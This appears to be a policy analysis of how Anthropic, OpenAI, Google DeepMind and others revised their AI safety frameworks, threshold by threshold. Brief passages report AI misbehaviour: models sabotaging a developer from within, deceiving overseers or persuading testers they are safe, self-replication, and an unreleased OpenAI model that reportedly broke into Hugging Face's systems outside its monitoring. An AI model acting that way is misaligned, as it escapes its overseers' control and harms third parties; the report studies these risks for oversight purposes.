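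The Midas Project, a nonprofit watchdog, logs edits to AI companies' policies, including unannounced ones, in its AI Policy Watchtower. The group also campaigns against what it calls corner-cutting, so its interpretations are those of a critic. Its earlier report on the companies' safety promises gave the highest grade, a B-, to Anthropic, according to Journal of Cyber Policy's *New Report from The Midas Project Finds AI Companies Fell Short*.

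The group's monitoring also covers whether companies follow their existing frameworks, which Zhu's study does not. Gallagher summarises the group's findings in *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments*. Some of the cases are close to de facto revisions.

OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex in February 2026 as its first model with High cyber capability. The Midas Project argued that this rating required safeguards against the model itself misbehaving, and that OpenAI hadn't put them in place. OpenAI replied that those safeguards were needed only if the model could also act autonomously over long periods. According to Gallagher, OpenAI says it has no robust way to test for that ability. Fortune (2026) reported that OpenAI called the framework's wording "ambiguous" and had tried to clarify it in the model's safety report. That report clarified the rule if OpenAI's reading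 is right, and changed it if its critics are right. Zhu's study wouldn't detect either one, because the framework's text stayed the same and the corpus excludes reports on individual models.

Google faced a similar dispute in the same month. It had promised to run new evaluations on any update that materially improved performance. An updated version of Gemini 3's Deep Think mode then scored 84.6% on a reasoning benchmark where Gemini 3 Pro had scored 31.1%. Google first told the Midas Project that its evaluations of the older model applied, and later added that it had run further ones. When Google released Gemini 3.1 Pro a week later, the group inferred, plausibly but from circumstantial evidence, that the updated Deep Think had already been running on the new model.

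xAI's case is simpler. A week after it published its limit on dishonesty, it released a coding model, Grok Code Fast 1, that scored 71.9% against a maximum of 50%. It argued that the limit didn't apply to a model built for coding. An exception for coding models might have been reasonable, but xAI never wrote one into the framework.

Monitors can also read too much into a deletion. In March 2025 the Midas Project noticed that Anthropic had removed its voluntary commitments to the Biden administration from its website. Jack Clark, an Anthropic co-founder, then said the company still intended to honour them (People of Color in Tech, *Anthropic Quietly Removes Commitments To Tackle AI Bias And Discrimination From Website*, 2025).

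Redlines are also easy to miss. Obsolete's *Anthropic is Quietly Backpedalling on its Safety Commitments* reported that Anthropic had dropped an early promise about a higher safety level. Obsolete later clarified that Anthropic's version history page didn't highlight the change but linked to a redline that discussed it.

### Listing every change

Zhu proposes that the law require developers to list each material change to a commitment and say whether it strengthens or weakens the commitment, so that readers can check the list against the text. This would be a modest burden, since the company has both versions and knows what it meant to change. The EU's AI Office could calculate the share of material changes that were not announced before any new law is passed, because it already receives each update from the companies that signed the code.

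Zhu's evidence that lists help is weaker than the argument for them. Accounts with more entries tended to leave less unannounced, but with only eight revisions that could easily be chance. Zhu contrasts OpenAI, which published twelve entries for 42 changes and left 57% of the changes unannounced, with Microsoft, which published six entries for 21 changes and left 86% unannounced. Both companies published two entries for every seven changes, so the number of entries per change can't explain why OpenAI's account was better. The difference presumably depends on whether an entry identifies a particular commitment.

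Zhu seems too quick to say that a redline would satisfy the duty "mechanically". In the one redlined revision Zhu traced, from version 3.0 to 3.1 of Anthropic's policy, the redline marked all five material changes, including two that Anthropic's written summaries didn't mention on the strict reading. But Anthropic didn't state the direction of those two changes, and readers had to pick the five out of fifteen marked passages. A redline with a short list of the material changes would be better than either alone. OpenAI's rewrite of its Preparedness Framework would be a good occasion to publish both.

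Even a perfect list of changes would leave out the evidence behind them. Google DeepMind once set its threshold for AI research at progress "substantially accelerating (e.g. 2x) from 2020-2024 rates". In version 3.0 it removed the figure and the dates, and announced that it had "sharpened" its thresholds. Under Zhu's proposal it would have had to write something like "removed the example of a doubling and the 2020–2024 baseline; weaker". That entry would be far more informative, but readers still couldn't tell whether Google DeepMind had found that a doubling was the wrong threshold or had a model that was about to reach it.

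## Why Anthropic revised its policy, version by version

Anthropic has published nine versions of its policy since 2023 and has given reasons for most of the changes. It has never explained a revision by citing an observation that an earlier version had named as grounds for a change. Anthropic made some revisions in response to what it learned about its models and tests, but the changes that loosened the policy most came when it had trouble complying with the policy or expected to.

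### Version 2.0: a year of testing

When Anthropic published version 2.0 of its policy in October 2024, it disclosed four ways it had fallen short of the first version over the previous year. It finished its most recent round of tests three days after the three-month deadline. Some tests left out basic ways of drawing out a model's abilities, such as letting it reason step by step or taking the best of several attempts. The company replaced its placeholder tests of autonomy without amending the policy, although on one reading the policy required an amendment. In one domain, it didn't design its tests to establish the sixfold safety buffer.

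Anthropic judged that these lapses posed minimal risk. It concluded that it needed more flexible rules and a better way to track compliance.

Anthropic then extended the three-month interval to six months, because the shorter one had made teams put frequent testing ahead of thorough testing. This is plausible, since a rushed test that misses much of what a model can do may be worse than a careful one three months later, and the missing techniques suggest that the teams were rushed. But Anthropic didn't say whether the three extra days had revealed any ability that a punctual test would have missed, which would have been evidence about the interval itself. The 2023 policy had allowed for a change in the other direction, saying that Anthropic might test more often if a model overshot a safety level.

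Anthropic based neither interval on a measurement of how fast models improve after training. In version 2.2, it explained that it counted these gains in calendar time because it had no metric for them.

Anthropic had a better case for dropping the sixfold buffer. It had found that it couldn't confidently predict, with its techniques, how far a current model was from a capability threshold. More effort on compliance might not have fixed that, because the science wasn't ready. Anthropic instead asked for informal estimates of how further scaling and research would affect a model's abilities.

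Anthropic kept the rule that a fourfold rise in effective compute calls for new tests, but dropped the sixfold buffer. A model that just misses the alert can grow almost fourfold before the next round of tests, so the schedule is safe only if the buffer is at least fourfold. The old buffer met this condition, but without an estimate of the current one, nobody can check whether the schedule is safe. Anthropic thought the risk was minimal while abilities improved fairly smoothly with scale, and added that quantitative predictions might become necessary later. It stated this key assumption openly, but didn't say how large a jump in ability would show that the assumption had failed.

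#### A threshold in the wrong place

Version 2.0 also contains the clearest case in the whole record of Anthropic deciding that a capability threshold was in the wrong place. Under the 2023 policy, a model that could copy itself and survive without help would need stronger safeguards. Anthropic turned this threshold into a checkpoint that called only for more tests and faster preparation. Anthropic explained that it had wanted some threshold in place while it developed a better sense of the threats. It now believed that these abilities, at the levels it had first considered, didn't require ASL-3 safeguards. (ASL stands for AI Safety Level, Anthropic's name for its tiers of protection. ASL-3 is the tier above the one that applied to all its models at the time.)

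This could well have been right, but the changelog doesn't cite the evidence that changed the company's mind, and the 2023 policy hadn't specified what would count as such evidence.

Other changes made the policy stricter. Anthropic added a threshold for models that can significantly advance AI development, because rapid progress could outpace its ability to test for new risks. It also reversed the burden of proof by requiring itself to show that a model was far enough below each threshold, rather than waiting for the model to pass a specified test. If it couldn't show this, it would treat the model as having crossed the threshold, a precaution that later became burdensome.

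#### A wider exception for rivals

Version 2.0 also widened Anthropic's exception for reckless competitors. Williams and Freund trace the change in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis for the research organisation GovAI. In 2023 the exception covered only an extreme emergency, such as a bad actor on course to cause an imminent global catastrophe. From version 2.0, Anthropic might lower its safeguards if another developer passed one of Anthropic's thresholds, or was about to, without equivalent safeguards. If Anthropic did so, it would also invest significantly in making the case for regulation to the US government.

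The changelog entry for version 2.0 doesn't mention this observation, which had been named as a reason to loosen the policy. It was the obvious one to cite if Anthropic ever wanted to stop promising to pause.

### Version 2.1: a promise to re-examine the thresholds

On 31 March 2025 Anthropic added a threshold for models that could substantially help the weapons programmes of moderately resourced states. It also split its AI research threshold in two. The lower level, AI R&D-4, is for models that could fully automate the work of an entry-level remote researcher at Anthropic, and the higher level, AI R&D-5, is for models that could dramatically accelerate AI progress.

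The more relevant change for this report was Anthropic's new promise to reconsider its whole list of capability thresholds whenever it upgraded to a new set of safeguards. This replaced a commitment to define the tests for each safety level by the time it developed models at the level below. Anthropic dropped that commitment on the grounds that capability thresholds don't naturally come in discrete levels.

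This is the closest Anthropic has come to a rule for checking whether its thresholds are in the right place. It is roughly a grade 2 on the six-step scale, a scheduled review, except that an upgrade by the company, rather than a date, would have triggered it. A surprising result elsewhere therefore wouldn't have started a review. But when an upgrade came, Anthropic would have had to ask whether the thresholds were right, as well as which models had crossed them.

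Anthropic upgraded within two months, activating its ASL-3 safeguards. No entry in its public log of policy updates describes a re-examination of the thresholds at that point. The company may have re-examined them privately, and it rewrote the list in February 2026.

Anthropic removed the promise from the policy's main text in version 3.0, less than eleven months after introducing it in version 2.1. It is still absent from the main text of the current version 3.4, and appears only in the changelog's description of version 2.1. Version 3.0 also stopped specifying fixed sets of safeguards for future levels, so nothing would have triggered the promise anyway. Anthropic could have tied it to something else, such as each new Risk Report.

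### Version 2.2: insiders

Version 2.2, effective 14 May 2025, changed one footnote. Previously, the ASL-3 security standard did not require Anthropic to stop highly sophisticated insiders working under a state's control. Version 2.2 extended this exemption to all sophisticated insiders and all state-compromised ones.

Anthropic defended this by saying its concern at this level was that many people with basic training could get help with weapons from an unguarded model. It argued that they were more likely to get that help through a universal jailbreak, a method that defeats a model's safeguards across many requests, than through stolen weights. Few employees could steal the weights, so they added little to the risk. For AI R&D-4, it considered the main danger to be a model sabotaging the company from within, which would not require stealing the weights.

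The argument is reasonable but incomplete. A single insider who published the weights would give everyone a model without safeguards, and the company couldn't recall the weights the way it can patch a jailbreak. The argument also doesn't depend on anything that happened in the spring of 2025, so Anthropic could have made it in October 2024, when the company last clarified which attackers the standard covered.

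Anthropic activated the ASL-3 safeguards on 22 May, eight days after narrowing the standard they had to meet. Holden Karnofsky, who advised the company on the policy, has since said that staff were confused about what the standard required. Some thought it meant stopping even technically sophisticated employees with authorised access, which he considers unrealistic in the time available. Others thought it required less. In the footnote, Anthropic adopted the version it could achieve. This doesn't make the argument about threats false, but it suggests why Anthropic acted on it that month.

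### Version 3.0: the end of the promise to pause

Until February 2026, Anthropic described its policy as a public promise not to train or deploy models that could cause a catastrophe unless safeguards kept the risks acceptable. In version 3.0 it gave up that commitment and separated what it would do alone from what it thought the whole industry should do.

#### The case for the change

Anthropic gave three reasons, which work together.

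Anthropic's tests had proved ambiguous. Its models passed most of the biology tests that the company could run quickly, so it could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low, but those results didn't show that the risk was high either. The company supported a long laboratory trial to find out, and the results were still unclear. Such studies also take so long that more powerful models are available before they finish.

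Anthropic had hoped to use evidence that a model had crossed a threshold to persuade other companies and governments to act. But governments had moved slowly, the political climate had shifted towards competitiveness and growth, and ambiguous evidence was a weak basis for intervention.

The third reason was that the next levels might require safeguards that no company could provide alone. For example, Anthropic cited a RAND report that describes its highest security level, SL5, as "currently not possible" and likely to need help from the national security community.

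The precautionary rule from version 2.0 turned these reasons into a serious problem for the policy. Under that rule, a company that can't show a model is below a threshold must treat the model as if it has crossed it. Anthropic could follow the rule at ASL-3 because the safeguards were feasible and affordable. At the next level, the same uncertainty could have forced Anthropic to stop, perhaps for years, over a danger it couldn't demonstrate to anyone else.

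Anthropic feared that if one developer paused while others continued, the least careful developers would set the pace and the careful ones would lose their ability to do safety research.

Karnofsky helped METR develop the original idea in 2023 and led the work on version 3.0. He takes significant responsibility for the change, and his argument for it goes further than the official one. He thinks the old policy did good when its goals were ambitious but achievable. Making models resistant to jailbreaks required cooperation from many departments with other priorities, and he believes Anthropic wouldn't have managed it without something like the policy. The goals for the next level had the opposite effect because they were so remote that staff could only try approaches that were unlikely to work, or make ordinary improvements and hope the requirement never applied.

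He also worries that the policy misdirected security work. It concentrated effort on protecting model weights, including by limiting how quickly data can leave the company's systems. This may have taken effort away from duller improvements that would protect against many kinds of attack.

Perhaps his most important point is that he felt enormous pressure to conclude in risk assessments that models lacked the abilities that defined the higher thresholds. If Anthropic declared that a model had crossed one of these thresholds, it would have to slow down or pause, at great cost and, in his view, with little public benefit. He doesn't believe the company made unreasonable calls, but he didn't want its judgements to depend on resisting that pressure.

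This reasoning reflects a general doubt about commitments. A commitment based on correct predictions makes it harder to do the wrong thing later, but if the predictions are wrong, it makes it harder to do the right thing. Karnofsky thinks a unilateral pause could be right in some circumstances, but he has very little confidence that anyone can write those circumstances down in advance.

#### How well the reasons support it

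The ambiguity of the tests is real evidence for revising the policy. Anthropic had assumed it could tell when a model crossed a threshold, and experience showed otherwise. But that finding doesn't by itself favour a looser policy, because it would equally have justified lower thresholds or far more spending on better tests. The argument for loosening in particular depends on the cost of the safeguards.

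Anthropic's illustration of the old policy's burden is weaker than it looks, because the RAND remark is about SL5. The policy's stated minimum for AI R&D-5 was security against theft by states, which Williams and Freund equate with RAND's SL4, one level lower. SL5 was still relevant because Anthropic had said it might need more than the minimum, but the old policy didn't require it. The argument therefore depends more on Karnofsky's judgement that the company couldn't protect its weights from states in time without a pause or something close to one. He reports that Anthropic's leadership saw a reasonable probability of reaching the relevant abilities within two years.

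The two accounts also differ on what prompted the revision. Anthropic lists the political climate among its main reasons. Karnofsky says that the poor prospects for regulation were already known and that the main purpose was to fix design flaws. He began pushing for the change in February 2025, before versions 2.1 and 2.2 and before Anthropic had run ASL-3 safeguards. Experience with those safeguards therefore can't have prompted his push, though it may have strengthened his case.

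The policy's exception for rivals specified what Anthropic would have to observe to justify lower safeguards, but Anthropic did not invoke it. Instead, the company loosened the policy based on a forecast. It wrote that the situation it feared, with one developer pausing while others continued without strong protections, had "not yet arisen" but was likely enough to prepare for.

Karnofsky considered waiting but decided against it, arguing that staff would have had to work from two incompatible plans in the meantime. He also thinks that dropping the commitment at the last possible moment would have sent other companies a worse signal than a principled revision, and that invoking the exception wouldn't have caused the public alarm some people imagine. These points are sensible, but outsiders can't check a forecast the way they could have checked, at least in part, whether a rival had crossed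 a threshold without safeguards.

#### Smaller losses in the same revision

Anthropic also dropped AI R&D-4, the lower of its two thresholds for AI research. Two weeks earlier, it had determined that its newest model, Claude Opus 4.6, didn't cross this threshold, but wrote that ruling it out with confidence was "becoming increasingly difficult". The timing looks bad, though the stakes were lower than they appear. Crossing the threshold would have required ASL-3 security, which Anthropic already had, and a written case that it had reduced the risks from misaligned models to acceptable levels. Anthropic had just published a report on the risk of sabotage by Opus 4.6 anyway, but dropping the threshold removed the obligation to argue that the risks were acceptable.

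In version 2.2, Anthropic included cyber operations in a list of abilities that might need stronger safeguards. It also wrote that evidence might emerge that these safeguards were unnecessary, for example because defenders could use similar abilities. This is one of the few places where the company described in advance what might count against a precaution. Anthropic removed the list in version 3.0, and Williams and Freund found no explanation in the new policy. If defensive uses had proved as valuable as Anthropic hoped, it could have cited them there as a reason.

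#### Criticism and replies

Williams and Freund disliked version 3.0 at first but then warmed to it. Their main worry is that without the promise to pause, Anthropic is more likely to deploy models with unacceptable risks. Breaking that promise would have drawn scrutiny from the public and perhaps regulators, whereas a Risk Report in which Anthropic admits to high risk but defends deployment would draw much less. An actual pause would also have been a credible warning to everyone else.

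They qualify this themselves. They had never thought a pause likely, and the exception for rivals had always made the promise conditional. They prefer an honest account of what Anthropic would do to a promise it wouldn't keep. They also value the Risk Reports, which cover some models the public can't use, and stress that Anthropic hasn't lowered any safeguard already in place.

Other critics felt misled because Anthropic had let people believe that the promise was binding. Karnofsky accepts that the company was responsible for that impression. He replies that it could always revise the policy, and he wants people to judge each change on its merits rather than presume that loosening is dishonourable. His reply is partly fair, but versions 2.1 and 2.2 still described a commitment not to train or deploy while he was already arguing inside the company for a different approach.

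Williams and Freund also feared that other developers would use the change as an excuse to weaken their own frameworks. Karnofsky doubts that any frontier company would pause significantly because of a policy like this, so he sees little harm in companies admitting that they wouldn't. In April 2026, Google DeepMind and Meta issued revisions that strengthened more of their existing commitments than they weakened, while xAI's revision in June weakened more than it strengthened. These revisions don't show whether Anthropic's change influenced other developers.

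Williams and Freund argue that if the problem is that no company can act alone, Anthropic should campaign harder for regulation. It has since done more of this. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei (2026), proposed a law with compulsory risk assessments, audits, evaluators embedded in companies and limits on the speed of AI development. His position gives the proposal some weight, though it came nine months after the company had relaxed its own policy.

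The criticism with the weakest reply is that Anthropic could have made more commitments that it could keep on its own. Williams and Freund suggest minimum staffing for safety goals, or board approval before the company deploys models above a certain level of ability. Anthropic could do either without having to stop state hackers or wait for rivals. Karnofsky's general caution about commitments applies much less strongly to these, since a company that came to regret a board approval rule would have lost little by having it.

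He is more persuasive on why outside review is compulsory only at a very high threshold. Few organisations have both the expertise and the independence to do it, and a careless reviewer with access to secrets could do damage that the company couldn't easily respond to in public. Even so, he thinks the threshold should ideally be somewhat lower, and says it is this high partly because of a lack of time.

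#### What has happened since

One test of version 3.0 is whether achievable goals get more done than unreachable ones. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* report that the company met one goal on 6 October 2026, almost three months ahead of its target. The goal was to build an internal method that finds ways around its biological and chemical weapons filters at least as well as all the participants in its bug bounty programme combined. When Anthropic set the goal, it described its confidence as only moderate. The early completion fits Karnofsky's theory, but the goal may also have turned out to be easy.

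Events have also complicated the argument about pausing. *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* (Eadicicco, 2026) reports that the company paused the general release of new frontier models at the end of November 2026 so that its protections could keep up. A company can evidently hold back without a binding promise to do so. Amodei still calls a halt to AI development infeasible and undesirable, but adds that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that nobody could build AI safely. That is a condition of sorts, but it appears in an essay and depends on a belief rather than an observation. Anthropic updated its policy page on 2 December but left the July text in force.

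### Versions 3.1 to 3.4: the thresholds keep moving

Anthropic revised the policy four more times by July 2026. Two of these revisions concern its threshold for AI research.

In version 3.0, a model reached this threshold if it could "compress two years of 2018 – 2024 AI progress into a single year". Readers pointed out that this might mean doubling the rate of progress or doubling the productivity of researchers. In version 3.1, Anthropic chose the first meaning. This makes the threshold harder for a model to reach, and so the policy looser, because doubling productivity doesn't necessarily double progress. Anthropic wrote on its website that the change didn't significantly alter the substance. In the policy's changelog, it called the revision mostly a clarification but acknowledged "some substantive changes" to the threshold.

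In version 3.4, Anthropic settled another doubtful case by deciding that a model doesn't cross the threshold if AI greatly speeds up research while overall progress stays constant or slows. Both decisions narrow the definition, but Anthropic also added a second way to cross the threshold, which is that a model could replace the company's whole research staff at a competitive cost. By version 3.4, the policy no longer referred to 2018–2024.

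Anthropic says these changes came from discussion, and ambiguity in a threshold is a good reason to rewrite it. But Karnofsky's warning about distorted judgement also applies here. Several of Anthropic's other obligations still depend on this threshold, and although they are milder than a pause, they give the company a reason to prefer a definition that its models don't meet.

Version 3.3, in May, rewrote the threshold for novel chemical and biological weapons. The table compares the two definitions.

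| | Version 3.0 | Version 3.3 onwards |
|---|---|---|
| What the model does | Significantly helps a team create and deploy a weapon | Substitutes for a world-leading specialist, from design to deployment |
| Who it helps | For example, a moderately resourced team backed by experts | A well-resourced team that would otherwise have to recruit the specialist |
| How bad the result could be | Far worse than COVID-19 | Comparable to COVID-19, or worse |

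The severity requirement became stricter for Anthropic because smaller disasters now count, but the ability requirement became looser. A model that halved the time an expert team needed would arguably have crossed the old threshold, but it wouldn't cross the new one unless it could also do a specialist's job. The looser ability requirement has the larger effect if models tend to assist experts before they can replace them, which seems likely.

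Anthropic said only that the new wording would "better track the threat model of concern". The wording assumes that scarce expertise is currently the main barrier to developing such weapons. If the main barrier turned out to be laboratory skill or materials, the threshold would be in the wrong place. Anthropic doesn't say it would move the threshold in that case.

Anthropic's August *Risk Report* (2026) lists both threshold changes among the revisions since the previous report. Readers comparing the two reports therefore need to check whether a different conclusion comes from changes in the models or in the threshold definitions.

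The remaining changes are about review. Version 3.2 let the Long-Term Benefit Trust demand an outside review of a Risk Report and veto the choice of reviewers. This partly answers the complaint that Anthropic judges its own work, although the company gave no reason for the change. Version 3.4 required Anthropic to disclose each redaction at a high level, as it had already done in its previous report. It also allowed different reviewers to examine different parts of a report.

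Two other changes in version 3.4 relaxed the rules. Anthropic must now share fully unredacted reports with at least 200 employees, rather than with all regular-clearance staff, and it cited the sensitivity of some material and the company's growth. A report may also now describe the situation as it stood up to 30 days before publication, because including last-minute developments had made it harder to be thorough. Anthropic made the same argument for the longer testing interval in 2024.

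### Observation or difficulty

Anthropic would have had some of these reasons even if complying had been no burden. It would still have found that it couldn't measure the buffer and that the biology tests were ambiguous. But it would have had no reason to test half as often, and little reason to take insiders off the list or give up the promise to pause.

Difficulty in complying isn't necessarily a bad reason to revise a policy. The discovery that a safeguard takes far more resources than anyone expected is also evidence, and ignoring it could waste effort that would reduce risk elsewhere. But almost any inconvenient rule can produce evidence of this kind. Anthropic could have addressed this in advance by writing, for example, that it would reconsider a required safeguard if its security staff and an outside reviewer both estimated that it would take more than two years to build. Outsiders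 could then have asked to see those estimates.

The table sorts the main changes by reason. "Judgement" means Anthropic gave an argument but cited no new finding. "Both" means that difficulty in complying seems to have contributed to the change, along with an observation or an argument about threats. Some of the sorting is debatable, but difficulty in complying played a part in five of the eleven changes that loosened the policy and in none of those that tightened it.

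| Version | Change | Reason given | Had an earlier version named it? | Direction | What it answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2.0 | Tests every six months, not three | Frequent tests crowded out thorough ones | No | Looser | Difficulty |
| 2.0 | Sixfold buffer dropped | Tests couldn't measure it | No | Looser | Both |
| 2.0 | Self-copying no longer triggers stronger safeguards | Not dangerous enough at that level | No | Looser | Judgement |
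| 2.0 | AI research threshold added | Progress could outpace testing | No | Tighter | Judgement |
| 2.1 | Threshold added for help to state weapons programmes | To clarify what needs more than ASL-3 | No | Tighter | Judgement |
| 2.1 | Promise to define the next level's tests becomes a promise to re-examine thresholds | Thresholds don't come in levels | No | Mixed | Difficulty |
| 2.2 | Sophisticated insiders excluded | Jailbreaks are likelier than theft | No | Looser | Both |
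| 3.0 | Promise to pause dropped | Ambiguous tests, slow governments, unreachable security | Only rivals' conduct, which Anthropic didn't invoke | Looser | Both |
| 3.0 | Lower AI research threshold dropped | None specific in the announcement | No | Looser | Not stated |
| 3.0 | Cyber operations no longer listed | None | Yes, defensive uses, which Anthropic didn't cite | Looser | Not stated |
| 3.0 | Risk Reports and Roadmap added | An earlier report and achievable goals had worked | No | Tighter | Observation |
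| 3.1 | AI research threshold means doubled progress, not productivity | Readers found it ambiguous | No | Looser | Judgement |
| 3.2 | Trust can demand outside review | None | No | Tighter | Not stated |
| 3.3 | Novel weapons threshold rewritten | Better match to the threat | No | Mixed | Judgement |
| 3.4 | Steady progress doesn't cross the AI research threshold | Discussion of a doubtful case | No | Looser | Judgement |
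| 3.4 | Full Risk Reports go to at least 200 staff, not all regular-clearance staff | Sensitive material, larger company | No | Looser | Judgement |
| 3.4 | Risk Reports may be up to 30 days behind | Late updates made thoroughness harder | No | Looser | Difficulty |
| 3.4 | Redactions disclosed | None | No | Tighter | Not stated |

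## How OpenAI, Google DeepMind and others explained their revisions

The other developers have explained their revisions more briefly than Anthropic, mostly citing general reasons such as experience, research or legal duties. Only OpenAI has tied a revision to specific events. It announced that revision, a rewrite of its Preparedness Framework, in August 2026 and hasn't finished it. Within about a year, OpenAI and Google DeepMind made opposite decisions about whether to track persuasion and whether to have lower levels of risk, and neither published a finding that would settle who was right.

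### OpenAI's 2025 revision

OpenAI gave four reasons for replacing its 2023 beta framework with version 2 in April 2025: stronger models would need more planning of safeguards, more companies were building frontier models, the field had gained experience, and advances in reasoning had let OpenAI add new abilities with less training than before.

OpenAI (2023) planned new tests whenever effective compute more than doubled or a major algorithmic breakthrough occurred. Effective compute includes better methods in principle, but someone has to estimate how much computing power each one is equivalent to, which is hard for a new way of teaching models to reason. That difficulty is good evidence for revising the rule. Version 2 dropped the doubling rule and required automated tests before every covered deployment. During development, OpenAI now tests a version of the model only if its forecasts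 suggest that the model could pose a severe risk before release. OpenAI therefore tightened testing at release and loosened the schedule during training, although this evidence was a reason to test more often at both stages.

OpenAI also dropped its 2023 rule that anyone proposing a change must summarise the evidence for and against it. Under version 2, the Safety Advisory Group reviews proposed changes and makes a recommendation. None of the twelve changelog entries mentions that the rule was dropped. The rule still applied while OpenAI was writing version 2, so an internal summary ought to exist for each major change, but OpenAI doesn't seem to have published any.

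### The dispute over persuasion

In 2023, persuasion was one of the four risks OpenAI tracked. A model would be rated Medium if it was about as persuasive as a typical op-ed, High if it matched a "country-wide change agent" and could dramatically affect elections, and Critical if it could convince almost anyone to act against their natural interest.

Version 2 of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework removed the persuasion category. OpenAI argued that many of the problems need society-wide solutions, and that it already prohibits political manipulation and investigates misuse. It added that persuasion doesn't fit the framework's criteria, citing the definition of severe harm. But in 2023 it had described a model rated Critical for persuasion as a powerful weapon for controlling nation-states, which seems severe enough to qualify. Version 2 doesn't say whether OpenAI still believes this.

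The blogger thezvi, in *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*, could find only one technical ground for excluding persuasion, the criterion that harm must be instantaneous or irremediable. He objects that persuasion may be hard to reverse because the people persuaded won't want to reverse it. He adds that a sufficiently persuasive model might convince its testers that it isn't dangerous.

Version 2 dropped persuasion of the public but kept some other parts of the old category, which in 2023 had included tests for deception and social engineering. It places a model that deceives its overseers under a research category called Undermining Safeguards, and social engineering under Long-range Autonomy.

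*OpenAI updated its safety framework* (Goldman and Kahn, 2025) reports several criticisms of the change. Oren Etzioni, who founded a group that fights AI-manipulated content, thought it was a mistake because language models are growing more persuasive. Courtney Radsch of Brookings said it ignored context, since persuasion may be far more dangerous to children or to people in authoritarian states. Miranda Bogen of the Center for Democracy & Technology worried about companies dropping risks just as models come close to posing them.

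Bogen's worry had some basis. Axios' *OpenAI updates its system for evaluating AI risks* (2025) reported that OpenAI's recent models had already reached Medium for persuasion. The 2023 rules allowed releases only up to Medium, so OpenAI would have had to reduce the risk of a model rated High before releasing it. Still, a country-wide change agent is far more persuasive than an op-ed, and a model at Medium may not have been close to High.

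An AI safety researcher not affiliated with OpenAI anonymously defended its decision to handle persuasion through its terms of service. He thought this was reasonable because persuasion is hard to evaluate before release and vaguer than, for example, help with a chemical attack. But OpenAI had been trying to evaluate it. The *o3-mini system card* refers to two human evaluations of persuasion for a model OpenAI released a few months before the revision.

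Neither side cited much evidence on how persuasive models are. Goldman and Kahn mention researchers at Cornell and MIT who found that conversations with chatbots got people to question conspiracy theories. This suggests that models can change firmly held beliefs, though in this case most observers would welcome the change. A study relevant to OpenAI's criteria would measure how long such effects last and whether counterarguments undo them. The exclusion would look sound if the effects faded within a week and hard to defend if they lasted through an election despite corrections, but OpenAI named neither result as a reason to reconsider.

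Harmful manipulation returned in May 2026 as one of four risks in the governance framework that explains how OpenAI meets its legal duties. OpenAI estimates the probability and severity of harm for the other three, but says it is still in the early stages of working out how to assess manipulation. It also repeats that monitoring after release may work better than testing beforehand. OpenAI seems to have restored the category to comply with the law rather than because its view had changed.

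### Levels and thresholds

OpenAI removed its Low and Medium risk levels, saying they "were not operationally involved" in its work. This is odd because Medium had been the highest level at which a model could be released. Thezvi thinks the practical rule hardly changed, because safeguards that "sufficiently minimize" a High risk would in effect reduce it to Medium. He regrets losing a scale on which outsiders could place each model.

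OpenAI had a better reason for changing how it judged safeguards. In 2023, it planned to add safeguards to a model and then rerun the same ability tests. OpenAI now calls that approach flawed in its changelog. A model trained to refuse may fail such a test but still help anyone with a good jailbreak. Under Version 2, OpenAI tests each safeguard instead. The post *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* praises this clearer structure but complains that the text doesn't specify how sure OpenAI must be that the safeguards work.

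OpenAI also moved several thresholds. The table compares the parts that changed most.

| Threshold | 2023 beta | Version 2 | Direction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cyber, Critical | Working exploits across all software projects | Working exploits in many hardened, critical systems | Stricter |
| Biological and chemical, High | Includes helping an expert develop a novel threat | Covers only help to novices with known threats | Looser |
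| Biological and chemical, Critical | Includes enabling anyone to create a known threat | Covers highly dangerous novel threats, or full automation | Looser |
| AI research, Critical | Fully autonomous research, such as finding a twofold efficiency gain | A superhuman research agent, or a generation's progress in a fifth of the time | Looser |
| Self-copying, Critical | Surviving and replicating profitably with minimal instructions | No threshold; a research category | Looser |

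OpenAI's new definitions explain some of this. A capability is now High if it makes an existing threat worse and Critical if it creates a new kind of threat, so help with a known weapon counts as High no matter who receives it. But in 2023 OpenAI had included weak novel threats at High because it saw them as an early sign of catastrophic ones, and Version 2 doesn't say that this reasoning was mistaken.

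OpenAI said the threat models for self-copying weren't mature enough for full tracking. Thezvi replied by citing a report that week on RepliBench, a new benchmark, which he read as showing that models were close to replicating on their own. Both claims could be true, because models could be close to an ability whose dangers nobody understands well, but that would be a poor reason to track it less closely.

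The changelog doesn't mention the stricter cyber wording, and thezvi called the cyber thresholds essentially unchanged. But when OpenAI rated Astra Critical in September 2026, it described a model that can find and exploit unknown flaws across "many well-protected systems", which closely matches version 2. The 2023 wording referred to all software projects, so OpenAI could have argued that exploiting flaws in many systems didn't meet it, although a model could also reach Critical by devising and carrying out novel attacks.

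### The clause on rivals

Version 2 also introduced the clause that lets OpenAI lower its safeguards if a rival releases a dangerous model without comparable safeguards. OpenAI reasoned that such a release could raise the risk to the world despite OpenAI's own safeguards and limit how much they could achieve. It cited no case in which this had happened.

Max Tegmark of the Future of Life Institute responded that "the race to the bottom is speeding up", and the AI critic Gary Marcus took the clause as a sign that competitive pressure governs OpenAI's decisions. Thezvi was more sympathetic and liked the requirement that OpenAI publicly acknowledge any adjustment, because it would draw attention to the lab that had acted recklessly. He wanted OpenAI to name that lab and have a trusted third party compare the safeguards. Otherwise, a company could use a rival that is well behind as an excuse.

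The clause made the framework looser, but it also specified in advance what would justify lowering the safeguards. The 2023 text contained no similar warning of the other changes in version 2.

### The rewrite that began in 2026

The causes of OpenAI's current rewrite are much clearer. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) cites preliminary evidence that Astra might be Critical and an incident in which another unreleased OpenAI model broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models.

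OpenAI had concentrated its monitoring on the work it considered riskiest, but the model that escaped wasn't part of that work, so at least one of its assumptions had failed. Constantin reports that OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, explained that the company had underestimated what the model could do. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reports that OpenAI stressed its new measures were part of a broader tightening and not simply a reaction to the breach.

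In Version 2, OpenAI said it expected to update the framework before any model reached Critical. But it didn't say what finding should shape the update, or name a monitoring failure as a reason for one.

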